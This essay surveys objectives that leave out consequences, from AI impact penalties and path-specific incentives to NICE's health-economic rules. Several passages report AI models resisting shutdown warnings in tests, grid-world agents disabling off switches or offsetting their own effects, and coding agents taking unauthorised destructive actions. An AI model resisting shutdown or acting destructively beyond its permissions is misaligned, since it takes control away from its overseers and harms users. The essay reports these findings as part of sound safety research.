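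Hudson's result is more optimistic than Thorstad's view. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the problem greatly reduce performance, and doubts that the evidence for the problem is strong enough to justify that loss. In one test of 13 models, the three most capable kept working on maths problems despite a shutdown warning 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In another team's test, explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models.

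When a clear instruction works, it takes less work than designing a new objective. But these results come from a low-stakes task, and they don't show that instructions would be enough for an agent whose training strongly rewarded staying switched on. An incentive test would at least help designers see which agents are likely to need more than instructions.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a recommender's influence on users' preferences instead of removing its incentive to influence them. Designers compare a user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and cap both the change at each step and the total change over time. A cap could limit the accidental drift that remained in the recommender experiment, but it would need a good measure of how far preferences had moved and would also restrict changes that the user welcomed.

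### Cutting paths in a health budget

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt don't apply their method to health budgets, but the dispute over unrelated costs has a similar structure. Korf and colleagues write costs and QALYs as two separate functions of the same health outcomes. Survival therefore affects a cost-effectiveness ratio along two paths:

treatment → survival → QALYs

treatment → survival → spending on other illnesses

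Excluding unrelated costs ignores effects along the second path but still counts those along the first. The comparison treatment is the default action, and spending on other illnesses stays at its level under that treatment. For treatment A, which added two years of life, this lowers the cost per QALY from £17,500 to £12,500. This exclusion is the usual practice in Morton and colleagues' four-way table, and it favours longer life.

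The reasons for using a path-specific objective don't support this cut very well. Spending on a survivor's hip replacement isn't delicate, because it is fairly easy to price and nobody worries that a committee will save lives to increase hospital bills. Survival is still on a path to the score, so the incentive to prolong life remains, but the objective no longer counts one of the costs of doing so.

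The argument for ignoring a causal path is much stronger when the objective would otherwise reward death. Suppose a system advises a pension ministry and scores policies by how much they improve the state budget. It compares modernising the payment system with closing a clinic, which would cause some pensioners to die earlier. Those deaths would raise the closure's score because the state would pay those pensions for less time.

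| £ million | Close the clinic | Modernise payments |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs saved | 10 | 15 |
| Pensions saved through early deaths | 30 | 0 |
| Effect on the budget | 40 | 15 |
| Score with the path from death to pensions cut | 10 | 15 |

The adviser recommends closing the clinic when its objective counts every causal path. When its designers exclude the path from deaths to pension savings, it recommends modernising payments instead, because deaths no longer count in a policy's favour.

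It also has no reason to avoid policies that kill people. If closing the clinic saved £20 million in running costs, closure would again score higher, 20 against 15, and the same pensioners would die as a side effect. The Czech tobacco balance likewise stayed positive even without the savings from early death. An adviser also needs an objective that counts lost years of life, or a rule that protects them.

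### A forecast and a choice need different accounts

Ignoring this causal path makes the adviser's score a bad budget forecast. Closing the clinic would improve the budget by £40 million, but the score counts only £10 million. The score can also understate costs. A screening programme that costs £5 million and leads to £20 million in extra pensions would appear to cost only £5 million, because pensions for people who live longer are on the same path as savings from people who die.

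The ministry can avoid this by separating its forecast from the calculation it uses to choose policies. The forecast should follow every path, including those from death to pensions, so that the ministry can set aside enough money. The calculation can leave some of those paths out. Similarly, an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't need false beliefs, because it uses the imagined course of events only to calculate its score.

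The two accounts have to stay separate in practice. If officials rank policies by their forecast effect on the budget, the savings from early death count again. A spending limit can also make them count. Suppose the adviser must keep the forecast deficit below a fixed limit, and the deficit is already close to it. A plan in which more pensioners die leaves room for other spending, so the adviser has an incentive to choose it. The ministry could prevent this by calculating the adviser's limit with pensions held at their default level and covering any difference from a separate reserve.

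A forecaster can also have an incentive to influence the outcome it predicts. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) consider a system rewarded for correct answers. If it is widely trusted, its forecast that a company will go bankrupt may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. Similarly, a forecast of low pension spending could come true by leading a ministry to cut care for the elderly.

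In one remedy, called a counterfactual oracle, chance determines whether people read each answer. If they do, the system gets zero reward, whether it is right or wrong. If nobody reads the answer, the system earns reward for accuracy once the truth is known. The system can therefore influence events only when it has nothing to gain. But it is trained to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer, so its forecast may be wrong if people change their plans after reading it.

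## Penalties for side effects and the choice of baseline

A path-specific objective removes a system's incentive to change part of the world, but it doesn't penalise the change. Another group of methods penalises every change the system makes, so designers don't have to list possible side effects in advance. In the standard test case, a robot could break a vase on its way across a room. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* traces this example to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

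Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's score at each step as

r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation d measures how far apart the two states are, and β is the weight on that deviation.

Suppose a robot loses 5 points for breaking a vase and 5 points for breaking eggs. It will walk around the vase if the extra time loses it only 1 point, but it will still break the eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points. Designers can get this behavior without specifying that vases matter more than eggs, but they must choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation from it.

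### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

The example below combines two of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds. One conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer, and another carries a vase towards a drop. If left alone, both objects reach the end of their belts at step 3. A robot earns 10 points for taking the vase off its belt, which it does at step 1. At every step up to step 10, it loses 1 point for each object that is whole in only one of the actual world and the baseline. The table shows the robot's score for three possible actions at step 2. If it puts the vase back, the vase breaks at step 5.

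| Robot's choice at step 2 | Baseline: starting state | Baseline: robot never acts | Baseline: robot skips its latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing more | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Takes the sushi off its belt | 10 | −6 | 10 |
| Puts the vase back | −4 | 8 | 10 |

When the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is still on its plate, the robot loses 8 points if the customer eats it. The robot therefore scores highest by taking the sushi away from the customer, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

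If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the sushi is no longer a problem, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot now loses 8 points if the vase stays unbroken. The robot scores highest by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back to be smashed. This behavior is called offsetting. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) used a baseline of this kind, the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on.

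*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a "stepwise" baseline, which is updated at each step to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. With this baseline, the robot neither gains nor loses by putting the vase back on the belt. The vase is still whole just after the robot returns it. When it breaks three steps later, it would also have broken if the robot had done nothing at that step, so the breakage is part of the baseline.

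To catch delayed harm, designers can simulate what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start. Suppose the robot loses 1 point, once, for each action that changes what eventually happens to an object. It then scores 9 for rescuing the vase and stopping, and 8 for either of the other plans.

### A system that cures a patient and cancels the effects

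Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then takes offsetting actions to keep the world's annual death statistics constant. The arithmetic is the same as for the vase. Suppose a system earns 100 points for curing a patient, and its baseline is the world in which it never acted. The patient is dead in that world, so everything they do after the cure, such as taking a job or having a child, counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is 2 points a month for 40 months, or 0.5 points a month if the system keeps the patient away from other people.

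| After the cure, the system | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the patient alone | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Isolates the patient | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Causes the patient's death after one month | 100 | 2 | 98 |

No positive penalty weight ranks these plans correctly, because they all earn the same reward and differ only in the penalty. If the designers double the weight, curing the patient and letting them live scores −60, so the system won't attempt it, but curing and then killing the patient still scores 96.

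A NICE committee uses much the same baseline when it compares treated patients with how they would have fared without treatment. It reaches a sensible answer because it counts the added years of life as a benefit, whereas under a penalty on all change they would count against the treatment.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Suppose the system earns 3 points for each month the patient is alive, instead of 100 at the start. Leaving the patient alone now scores 40 and causing death after a month scores 1, so the reward no longer favors killing. But isolating the patient scores 100, because the new reward protects the patient's survival but not the things that make survival worthwhile.

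*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises other objections to this repair. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore real side effects. Some tasks have no end point. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

The stepwise baseline avoids this by penalising the cure once, when the system carries it out. Nothing the system does to the patient later can cancel that penalty. But the same feature discourages an agent from cleaning up after itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the measure uses simulated futures, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it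 opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. A measure that penalises every change would even penalise the agent again for closing it.

Whether offsetting is good depends on what the task is for. The open door was only a means of getting to the shop, while the patient's later life is the reason for the cure. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to tell these cases apart. The agent would have to leave alone anything that follows from reaching the goal, but could undo its other effects. Their proposal requires a known graph and a task with a definite goal, and they describe offsetting as an unsolved problem.

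### Measuring the size of a change

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let R(x, y) be γ raised to the number of steps needed to get from state x to state y, or zero if y cannot be reached from x. The "unreachability" of the baseline s′ from the current state s is then 1 − R(s, s′). This reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so once an agent has broken one vase, breaking more does not increase the penalty.

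Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the options the agent has left with those it would have had. It is the average, over every state z, of

max(R(s′, z) − R(s, z), 0)

Suppose a box blocks the agent's way in an environment with 100 possible states. Pushing the box into a corner makes 60 of them unreachable, while pushing it aside makes 20 unreachable. With γ = 1, the relative reachability penalty is 0.6 for pushing the box into the corner and 0.2 for pushing it aside. The unreachability penalty is 1 for both if neither push can be exactly reversed. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines, but agents with the relative reachability penalty did not.

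Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could still earn under the i-th of them after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's score is

r − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

If three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 10 and 5 after doing nothing, and breaking a machine cuts the second to 2, the fraction is 8/25, or 0.32. At the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues normally used, the agent loses 0.21 points for breaking the machine.

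The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They argue that this works because many goals depend on the same things, so an action that damages one often damages others.

They tested variants of the method in five small grid worlds. The agent could push a box into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

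| Method | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, never-acting baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, never-acting baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
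| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, all changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because the agent can achieve more by doing so than by being shut down. This is the reason for penalising gains as well. The full method passed the off-switch test only with a model that could look several steps ahead.

Relative reachability's failures came from design choices that could be changed. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures worked well with the stepwise baseline in the sushi, vase and box worlds. They didn't test that combination on the off switch.

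### Preserving the ability to do future tasks

Side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and it can't put flowers in a vase it has broken. The future-tasks method, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, therefore gives the agent an extra reward for each possible future task, in proportion to how quickly it could complete that task from its current state.

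By itself, this reward encourages interference. An agent that takes the sushi can do future tasks involving sushi. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues also count the steps the task would take from the never-acting baseline. In a world without chance events, each future task contributes an amount proportional to

γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's state and n′ the number from the baseline. At γ = 0.9, a task that takes 2 steps from one state and 5 from the other contributes 0.59, whichever state is closer. The agent therefore gains nothing by improving on the baseline. If the customer eats the sushi in the baseline, tasks involving it contribute zero, so there is no reason to take it.

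The same filter leaves the cured patient unprotected. Any future task that needs the patient alive is impossible in the baseline, so it contributes zero whether the patient lives or dies. In deterministic environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with that baseline, and it relies on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting.

In the experiments, an agent that earned extra reward only for being able to return to its starting state avoided the vase. It failed in the box world and in puzzles where it collected coins, because those tasks required irreversible actions. The future-tasks agent caused no side effects in any world where the researchers could calculate its reward exactly, but without a baseline it took the sushi every time. On a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation caused about one side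 effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

### What a penalty on change leaves unsettled

With all of these methods, designers still have to specify, at least partly, which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of its waste. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points an hour, but one releases 10 kg of oxygen and the other 2 kg of poison. With a penalty of λ points per kilogram, their scores are 10 − 10λ and 10 − 2λ. The controller therefore chooses the poison for any λ between 0 and 5, and shuts the plant down if λ is higher. A penalty like this would also discourage the controller from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so. Designers can choose auxiliary goals for attainable utility preservation that reflect their values,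 but then they again have to specify what they care about.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. A driver who stops acting at any point on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled the coffee anyway.

Almost any action changes chaotic systems such as the weather. An agent that predicts these changes accurately may do nothing, because every action would carry a large penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world in coarser terms and comparing probabilities instead of exact courses of events. A robot's walk across a room may change where every raindrop falls next month without noticeably changing the chance of a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues favoured the idea but knew of no method that had implemented it.

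Comparing probabilities with the baseline also has a drawback. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let that accident happen and otherwise avoid breaking the vase. But if it stopped the visitor and broke the vase itself 10% of the time, the probabilities would still match the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the agent's effects with what this particular visitor would have done, but say they don't know how to do so outside a simulation.

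The weight is also hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the range of useful weights may be very small. If an agent does nothing at weights above 2 and causes harm below 1.9, designers who lower λ from 2.6 in steps of 0.5 will go straight from a useless agent to a harmful one.

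### Side effects of language-model agents

Nobody can list every state that a language-model agent working with files, emails and bookings might reach. Some recent work adapts the earlier penalties. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the attainable utilities with scores from several overseers and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks a version of attainable utility preservation above the task reward but below deference to people, access to the off switch, and truthfulness.

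Developers have also dealt with particular side effects directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the model was working. OpenAI trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. A penalty based on the starting state would have encouraged the model to revert the user's edits, because it would have counted them as damage.

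That training protects one kind of change. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised destructive actions in 0.019% of internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model treating any action as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited it. General penalties aim to discourage changes that nobody thought to prohibit. Unauthorised changes are common enough to justify the effort, since *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found them in 15.2% of agents' runs.

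Other researchers judge each action by whether someone could undo it, much as the unreachability measure did. *POLAR* (2026) gives a tool call the full score if it has an exact inverse, a lower score if undoing it loses something, and zero if it is irreversible. This is more sensitive than a yes-or-no test, but deleting one file and deleting a thousand still both score zero. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or prompt can't make actions easier to undo, and that developers have to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel. That is true of actions the agent has already taken, but a better planner could leave the irreversible ones until last.

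Even an action that changes nothing outside the agent can remove options. Someone who has read the names on a pile of job applications can no longer assess them blind. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in 60 small worlds where reading a record can rule out a later change. In some worlds the agent should leave the record unread, and in others reading it is required or useful enough to justify the loss. A penalty for altering files would not count the options lost by reading. Relative reachability could count them if the designers' description of a state includes what the agent has seen.

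## Reasons for leaving real consequences out

A health service can treat only one of two patients, who are the same age and have the same illness. Treatment would give either of them one more quality-adjusted life year (QALY), but the first patient would pay £10,000 more tax than the second over the rest of her life. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, that money could buy 0.4 QALYs for other people, so counting it gives her treatment a score of 1.4 and the other patient's a score of 1. Many people would object to choosing her on that basis, even though the extra tax is a real consequence.

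*Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (Brock, 2003) gives the main argument for counting the extra tax. Indirect benefits are as real as direct ones, and anyone who ignores some benefits will sometimes pick the worse option. The extra money could also meet needs as serious as the second patient's. A health service could spend the whole £10,000 on one person, for whom 0.4 QALYs is nearly five months in full health, even though the same sum spread over 50 million adults is 0.02p each, which seems too little to weigh against anyone's health. The argument is weaker in practice, because tax goes to the treasury, and other patients benefit only if the government passes the money on.

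### Does being useful give a patient a stronger claim?

Brock also sets out the fairness objection, using an idea from the philosopher John Broome. A claim to treatment is a duty owed to the patient herself, and fairness is about satisfying claims. If medical need creates the claim, two people with equal needs have equal claims. The first patient's taxes may be a reason to treat her, but nobody owes her treatment because of them. If only one patient can have the treatment, a lottery is fair. Brock accepts that a large enough benefit to others can justify overriding the lottery, but he thinks doing so would still be unfair to the patient who loses.

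How much good is lost by holding a lottery depends on the case. Suppose one dose of a serum can save either an ordinary patient or a surgeon who will go on to save five other people.

| Rule | Surgeon's chance of the serum | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the surgeon's future patients and toss a coin | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Give each side a chance in proportion to its numbers | 6/7 | 5.3 |
| Save the most people | 1 | 6 |

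Brock favours proportional chances in a smaller version of this case, which give the ordinary patient some chance and lose far fewer lives than a coin toss.

The philosopher Frances Kamm has a different objection. She argues that a health service treats patients merely as means when it turns them away for not being useful to others, and Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people that way. Du Toit and Millum (2016), in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, reply with the example of a sweatshop owner who gives workers a break only because it raises output, with no weight given to the workers' own good. They argue that a health service that counts taxes still counts each patient's health for its own sake, so it doesn't treat anyone merely as a means.

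Kamm counts some benefits that reach one person through another. Suppose three people need a drug, and one of them can run fast enough to carry a share of it to another. Kamm thinks it fair to give the drug to the runner, but unfair to prefer a doctor who would save the same person by operating. Like a path-specific objective, her rule counts a person's survival when it comes about in one way but not in another.

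Her reason is that we should use a resource only for the outcome it was designed to produce. But nobody designed a kidney, and a company may have developed a cancer drug to shrink tumours, prolong lives or make money. Du Toit and Millum therefore define an indirect benefit as one that goes to someone other than the person who needs and receives the treatment.

They then argue that indirectness by itself makes no moral difference. Suppose a single dose of a drug could save either of two patients, who differ only in that one has a sick child who will die without her care. Ignoring the child gives no weight to one of the three people whose lives are at stake. The other patient might complain that numbers shouldn't decide who lives. But he could make the same complaint if the dose could either save him or be split in half to save both the mother and child directly.

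This is convincing for the child, but it doesn't settle the taxpayer's case. Du Toit and Millum leave open whether economic benefits, or very small ones, should count at all. The philosophers Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Sigurd Lauridsen would let a health service accept worse health results to serve more urgent interests outside health. A family's need to keep its only income might be urgent enough, but a slightly lower tax bill for everyone probably wouldn't be.

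Preferring patients with jobs also adds to the disadvantages of people without them. However, counting lost work can help the poorer group. Du Toit and Millum point out that a physical disability from a road accident makes manual labourers miss more work than better-paid office workers. Counting only the patients' own health would give the two groups equal priority for rehabilitation.

### Why NICE leaves out earnings

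In 1962, a new dialysis centre in Seattle had room for 17 people, while about 10,000 Americans a year were dying of kidney failure. A committee, which became known as the God Committee, openly chose patients by their usefulness to society. According to du Toit and Millum, it ruled out anyone who was over 45 or couldn't pay, then favoured parents, the educated and the employed. The organisation that allocates donated organs in the United States now considers medical condition, waiting time and distance from the organ, but not social value. Still, few people object when pandemic plans give health workers the first vaccines so that they can treat everyone else.

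The British government later proposed a more systematic way of counting patients' contributions. *Department of Health proposals for including wider societal benefits* (Miners, Cairns and Wailoo, 2013) reviewed the plan for NICE. The Department of Health wanted to estimate what each group of patients produces, through paid and unpaid work, and subtract what the group consumes. The department would convert the balance into QALYs at £60,000 each and adjust the threshold accordingly.

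One of their examples is a treatment that costs £50,000 and brings two QALYs, which puts it exactly at a threshold of £25,000. It also brings society a net £12,000, or 0.1 QALYs for each QALY gained. The care it displaces would have brought £30,000, or 0.25. Without the plan's separate weights for the burden of illness, the new threshold is

£25,000 × (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.25) = £22,000

and the treatment fails.

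The plan used men's and women's actual wages, so an hour of a woman's paid work counted for less. People who were ill, young or old also scored lower on paid work than healthy middle-aged men. The estimates of unpaid childcare included only the youngest child, and only during potential working hours.

Better health could lower a patient's score, because healthier people spend more and the plan treated their spending as a cost to everyone else. A patient who recovered, earned an extra £500 a month and spent it all would be better off but would add nothing to the balance.

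NICE rejected the plan in January 2014. PharmaTimes' *NICE rejects “wider societal benefit” test for new drugs* (2014) quotes NICE's report to its board, which said it would be "quite wrong" to base a decision about a treatment on its patients' age. Shearer, Byford and Birch (2017), in *Reflections on the NICE decision to reject patient production losses*, also found it hard to reconcile counting lost production with a health service that treats everyone regardless of ability to pay. They add that a tax-funded service may legitimately pursue aims other than health, but will produce less health if it does.

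The fairness objection is strong here because the effect of counting earnings depends so much on age, sex and wages. It moved Swedish men in their fifties ahead of women in their sixties, and the women could not improve their position. In its current manual, NICE gives a different reason for excluding productivity. It doesn't set the NHS budget, and its job is to recommend efficient uses of the money the NHS and social services already have.

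### When a limited remit works

Many public bodies have limited responsibilities. Brock gives the example of criminal courts, which should punish only people convicted of crimes, not other bad people. A judge who uses trials to punish his enemies doesn't change what courts are for. Such limits protect people from officials who might otherwise weigh whatever they liked.

A limited remit also keeps officials to subjects they understand. Health planners are trained to judge the effects of treatments, but they usually have little training in predicting economic effects. Brock warns that prejudice can easily affect those predictions. For instance, people tend to undervalue work done in the home, mostly by women, compared with paid work.

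But a health service can't justify ignoring an effect just by pointing out that its purpose is health. Someone also has to argue that this purpose is better than a broader one, because, as Brock notes, the people who run and use a health system can change its purpose. Germany, for example, created its first national health system partly to strengthen the state through a healthier workforce.

A narrow remit is a sound division of labour if another body is responsible for the effects left out and the two can make a deal. Suppose a drug-treatment programme costs the NHS £10 million, produces 200 QALYs and saves the police and prisons £6 million. The NHS would refuse to fund it at £50,000 per QALY, and the justice ministry wouldn't spend £10 million to save £6 million. But for the state as a whole, the net cost is £4 million, or £20,000 per QALY. If the ministry pays the £6 million it expects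 to save, the NHS can approve the programme without widening its remit.

NICE gives drug treatment and crime as an example of this problem. Analysts may estimate savings to other public bodies if the Department of Health and Social Care agrees, but they must report these savings separately from the main analysis.

A deal is less likely when the cost falls on people with no budget and no say in the decision. Suppose a hospital saves £2,000 by sending a patient home early, and a relative then provides 150 hours of care, worth £2,250 at £15 an hour. The hospital reports a saving even though the total cost has gone up by £250. NICE's manual permits a separate analysis that includes relatives' time if the NHS or social services might otherwise have provided the care. This at least lets a committee see when a saving comes from moving work to a family.

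### Counting families and carers

Effects on families can be large enough to change decisions. *Measuring and valuing spillover effects in caregivers and families* (Dang, Tabinga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies published since 2017. In some analyses, including those of treatments for Alzheimer's disease and childhood illnesses, counting relatives' health and unpaid care lowered cost-effectiveness ratios by 31% to 42%. In over a third of cases, counting these effects moved the ratio across a commonly used threshold. In a smaller group of studies, it raised the ratio.

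The table shows how both can happen with a treatment that costs £30,000 and gives the patient one QALY.

| Effect on the carer | Carer's QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | – | £30,000 |
| The patient needs less care | +0.5 | £20,000 |
| The patient lives longer and needs care throughout | −0.2 | £37,500 |

In the last row, the treatment scores worse because it keeps alive a patient whom a relative has to look after. An analyst who counts only the strain of caring will therefore treat the patient's death as a relief. Kearns points out that delaying a death also gives carers more time with the person and postpones their bereavement. Dang and colleagues similarly distinguish the effects of caring for someone from those of caring about them. An analysis that includes the effects of caring for a patient should also include the effects of caring about them.

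Patients who live alone may have no carer whose health could improve, so counting carers raises a fairness problem similar to the one with the two taxpayers. *Caring for Carers* identifies the effect on equity as one of two main moral issues. Even so, the case for counting carers is stronger than the case for counting taxes, because a carer who becomes depressed or exhausted has a health need of her own.

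NICE counts carers' health only when there is evidence that a condition substantially affects it. Its committees compare treatments, not individual patients, so they never rank one patient's family against another's. They may still favour treatments for conditions whose patients usually have carers.

*The case for adopting a broader perspective on value* (Radu, 2026) also lists lost work, education and leisure, as well as financial effects on relatives. These effects are hard to measure. Dang and colleagues report estimates of the cost of unpaid care that range from $30 to over $80,000 a year within the same disease area. Because the figures are so uncertain, it makes sense to show a committee the result both with and without them.

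### Where to stop counting

If relatives count, it is hard to justify excluding future relatives. When doctors save a young woman's life, the health service may later pay for her to give birth, then for her child's care, and eventually for her grandchildren's. Kearns quotes the health economist Anthony Culyer, who called this an "ad nauseam problem of infinite regress". The only limits Culyer saw on which costs to consider were discounting and the expense of estimating them.

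Discounting does make the total finite. Suppose each survivor has one descendant in every later generation, the generations are 30 years apart, and each person has the same net effect. At NICE's standard rate of 3.5%, each generation counts for about 0.356 of the one before. All the later generations together add

0.356 + 0.356² + 0.356³ + … ≈ 0.55

of the effect of the first. At a rate of 1.5%, they add almost 1.8 times that effect, so discounting alone doesn't make them negligible.

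Counting descendants' costs also raises the question of whether to count their lives. Suppose a treatment costs £300,000 and gives a woman ten QALYs, or £30,000 per QALY. She later has a child who gains 20 QALYs and whose medical care costs £1,300 per QALY. Adding only the cost of the child's care raises the ratio to £32,600 per QALY. Adding the child's QALYs as well lowers it to about £10,900, so counting descendants' lives would strongly favour patients who are likely to have children.

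A health service can reasonably stop before that point because its purpose is to care for people, not to increase their number. This is a judgement about whose interests count, so it would apply even if the estimates were easy to make. It doesn't justify leaving out the woman's own later care, since she is already a patient.

An analyst can ask whether including other distant effects could change the decision. If a treatment brings two QALYs at £15,000 each and the threshold is £25,000, extra costs matter only if they could exceed £20,000. The analyst should apply this test to all the omitted costs together, because several small ones may add up to more than £20,000.

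Another test is whether an estimate is worth what it costs. If a study has a 5% chance of preventing a £2 million mistake, it is worth up to £100,000. The cost of an estimate can change, though. Du Toit and Millum argue that data on indirect benefits are scarce partly because policymakers haven't asked for them, and that counting such benefits would encourage researchers to collect the data.

Both tests work best with a short list of options, because an optimiser may find a plan in which an effect that had seemed negligible is enormous.

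### Preferences that get no weight

Some effects are immediate and easy to predict, but people still think they shouldn't count. Brock mentions the pleasure a sadist takes in someone's suffering, which many would say is no reason against relieving that suffering. Suppose an act of cruelty reduces its victim's well-being by 100 units and gives 200 spectators one unit each. If the spectators' pleasure counts, the act produces a net gain of 100 units.

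The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a form of utilitarianism, would exclude the spectators' pleasure, so the score for the cruelty would be −100. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people and therefore has no reason to satisfy antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice.

Excluding sadistic preferences is easy to accept, but the exclusion is harder to apply to envy. Someone who resents a neighbour's privileges may be envious, or may be right that the privileges are unfair. Designers therefore need a view of what is fair before they can decide which preferences to exclude, and they can't get that view from the objective itself.

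The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. He would count personal preferences, about what people want for themselves, but not external preferences, about what others should have. Suppose a town can build either a theatre or a swimming pool. Fifty residents would use the theatre and 40 would use the pool. Another 20 would use neither, but want the pool because they admire athletes. If everyone's preference counts, the pool wins 60 to 50. Dworkin considered this double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and from those of their admirers.

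H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that nobody in such a case counts twice. Each of the 20 admirers has expressed one preference, and leaving it out means ignoring that person. Dworkin's rule would also exclude generous preferences, such as a healthy person's wish that the NHS should not abandon dialysis patients.

External preferences are also hard to separate from effects on the people who hold them. A woman's wish that her husband get treatment is an external preference. If he doesn't get it and she becomes depressed, she has lost some of her own health, and NICE can count that loss.

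## What tests of AI systems leave uncounted

Designers sometimes have good reasons to leave an effect out of an objective, but those reasons rarely justify leaving it out of a test. A health service that refuses to rank patients by the taxes they pay can still check whether its decisions favour high earners. A test also counts only some effects, and if it counts the same ones as the objective, it can't reveal the harm that the objective leaves out.

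In the notation V(a), each effect has a switch s in the objective. Let t be its switch in the test. A harm that the objective omits (s = 0) affects the test result only if the test counts it (t = 1). The planner who put all ten units into one good would get a perfect score on a test that counted only that good.

Developers often test a system only on the consequences its objective counts, because they already have that data from training and it is the easiest to use.

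### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that the sample was 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white. It also cites an industry estimate that such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year.

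The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted what their care would cost. Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 of care, but one has trouble getting to a doctor and receives only $6,000 of it. Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank that patient lower.

US health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so when an algorithm scored patients by predicted cost, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients who scored high enough to be automatically selected for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

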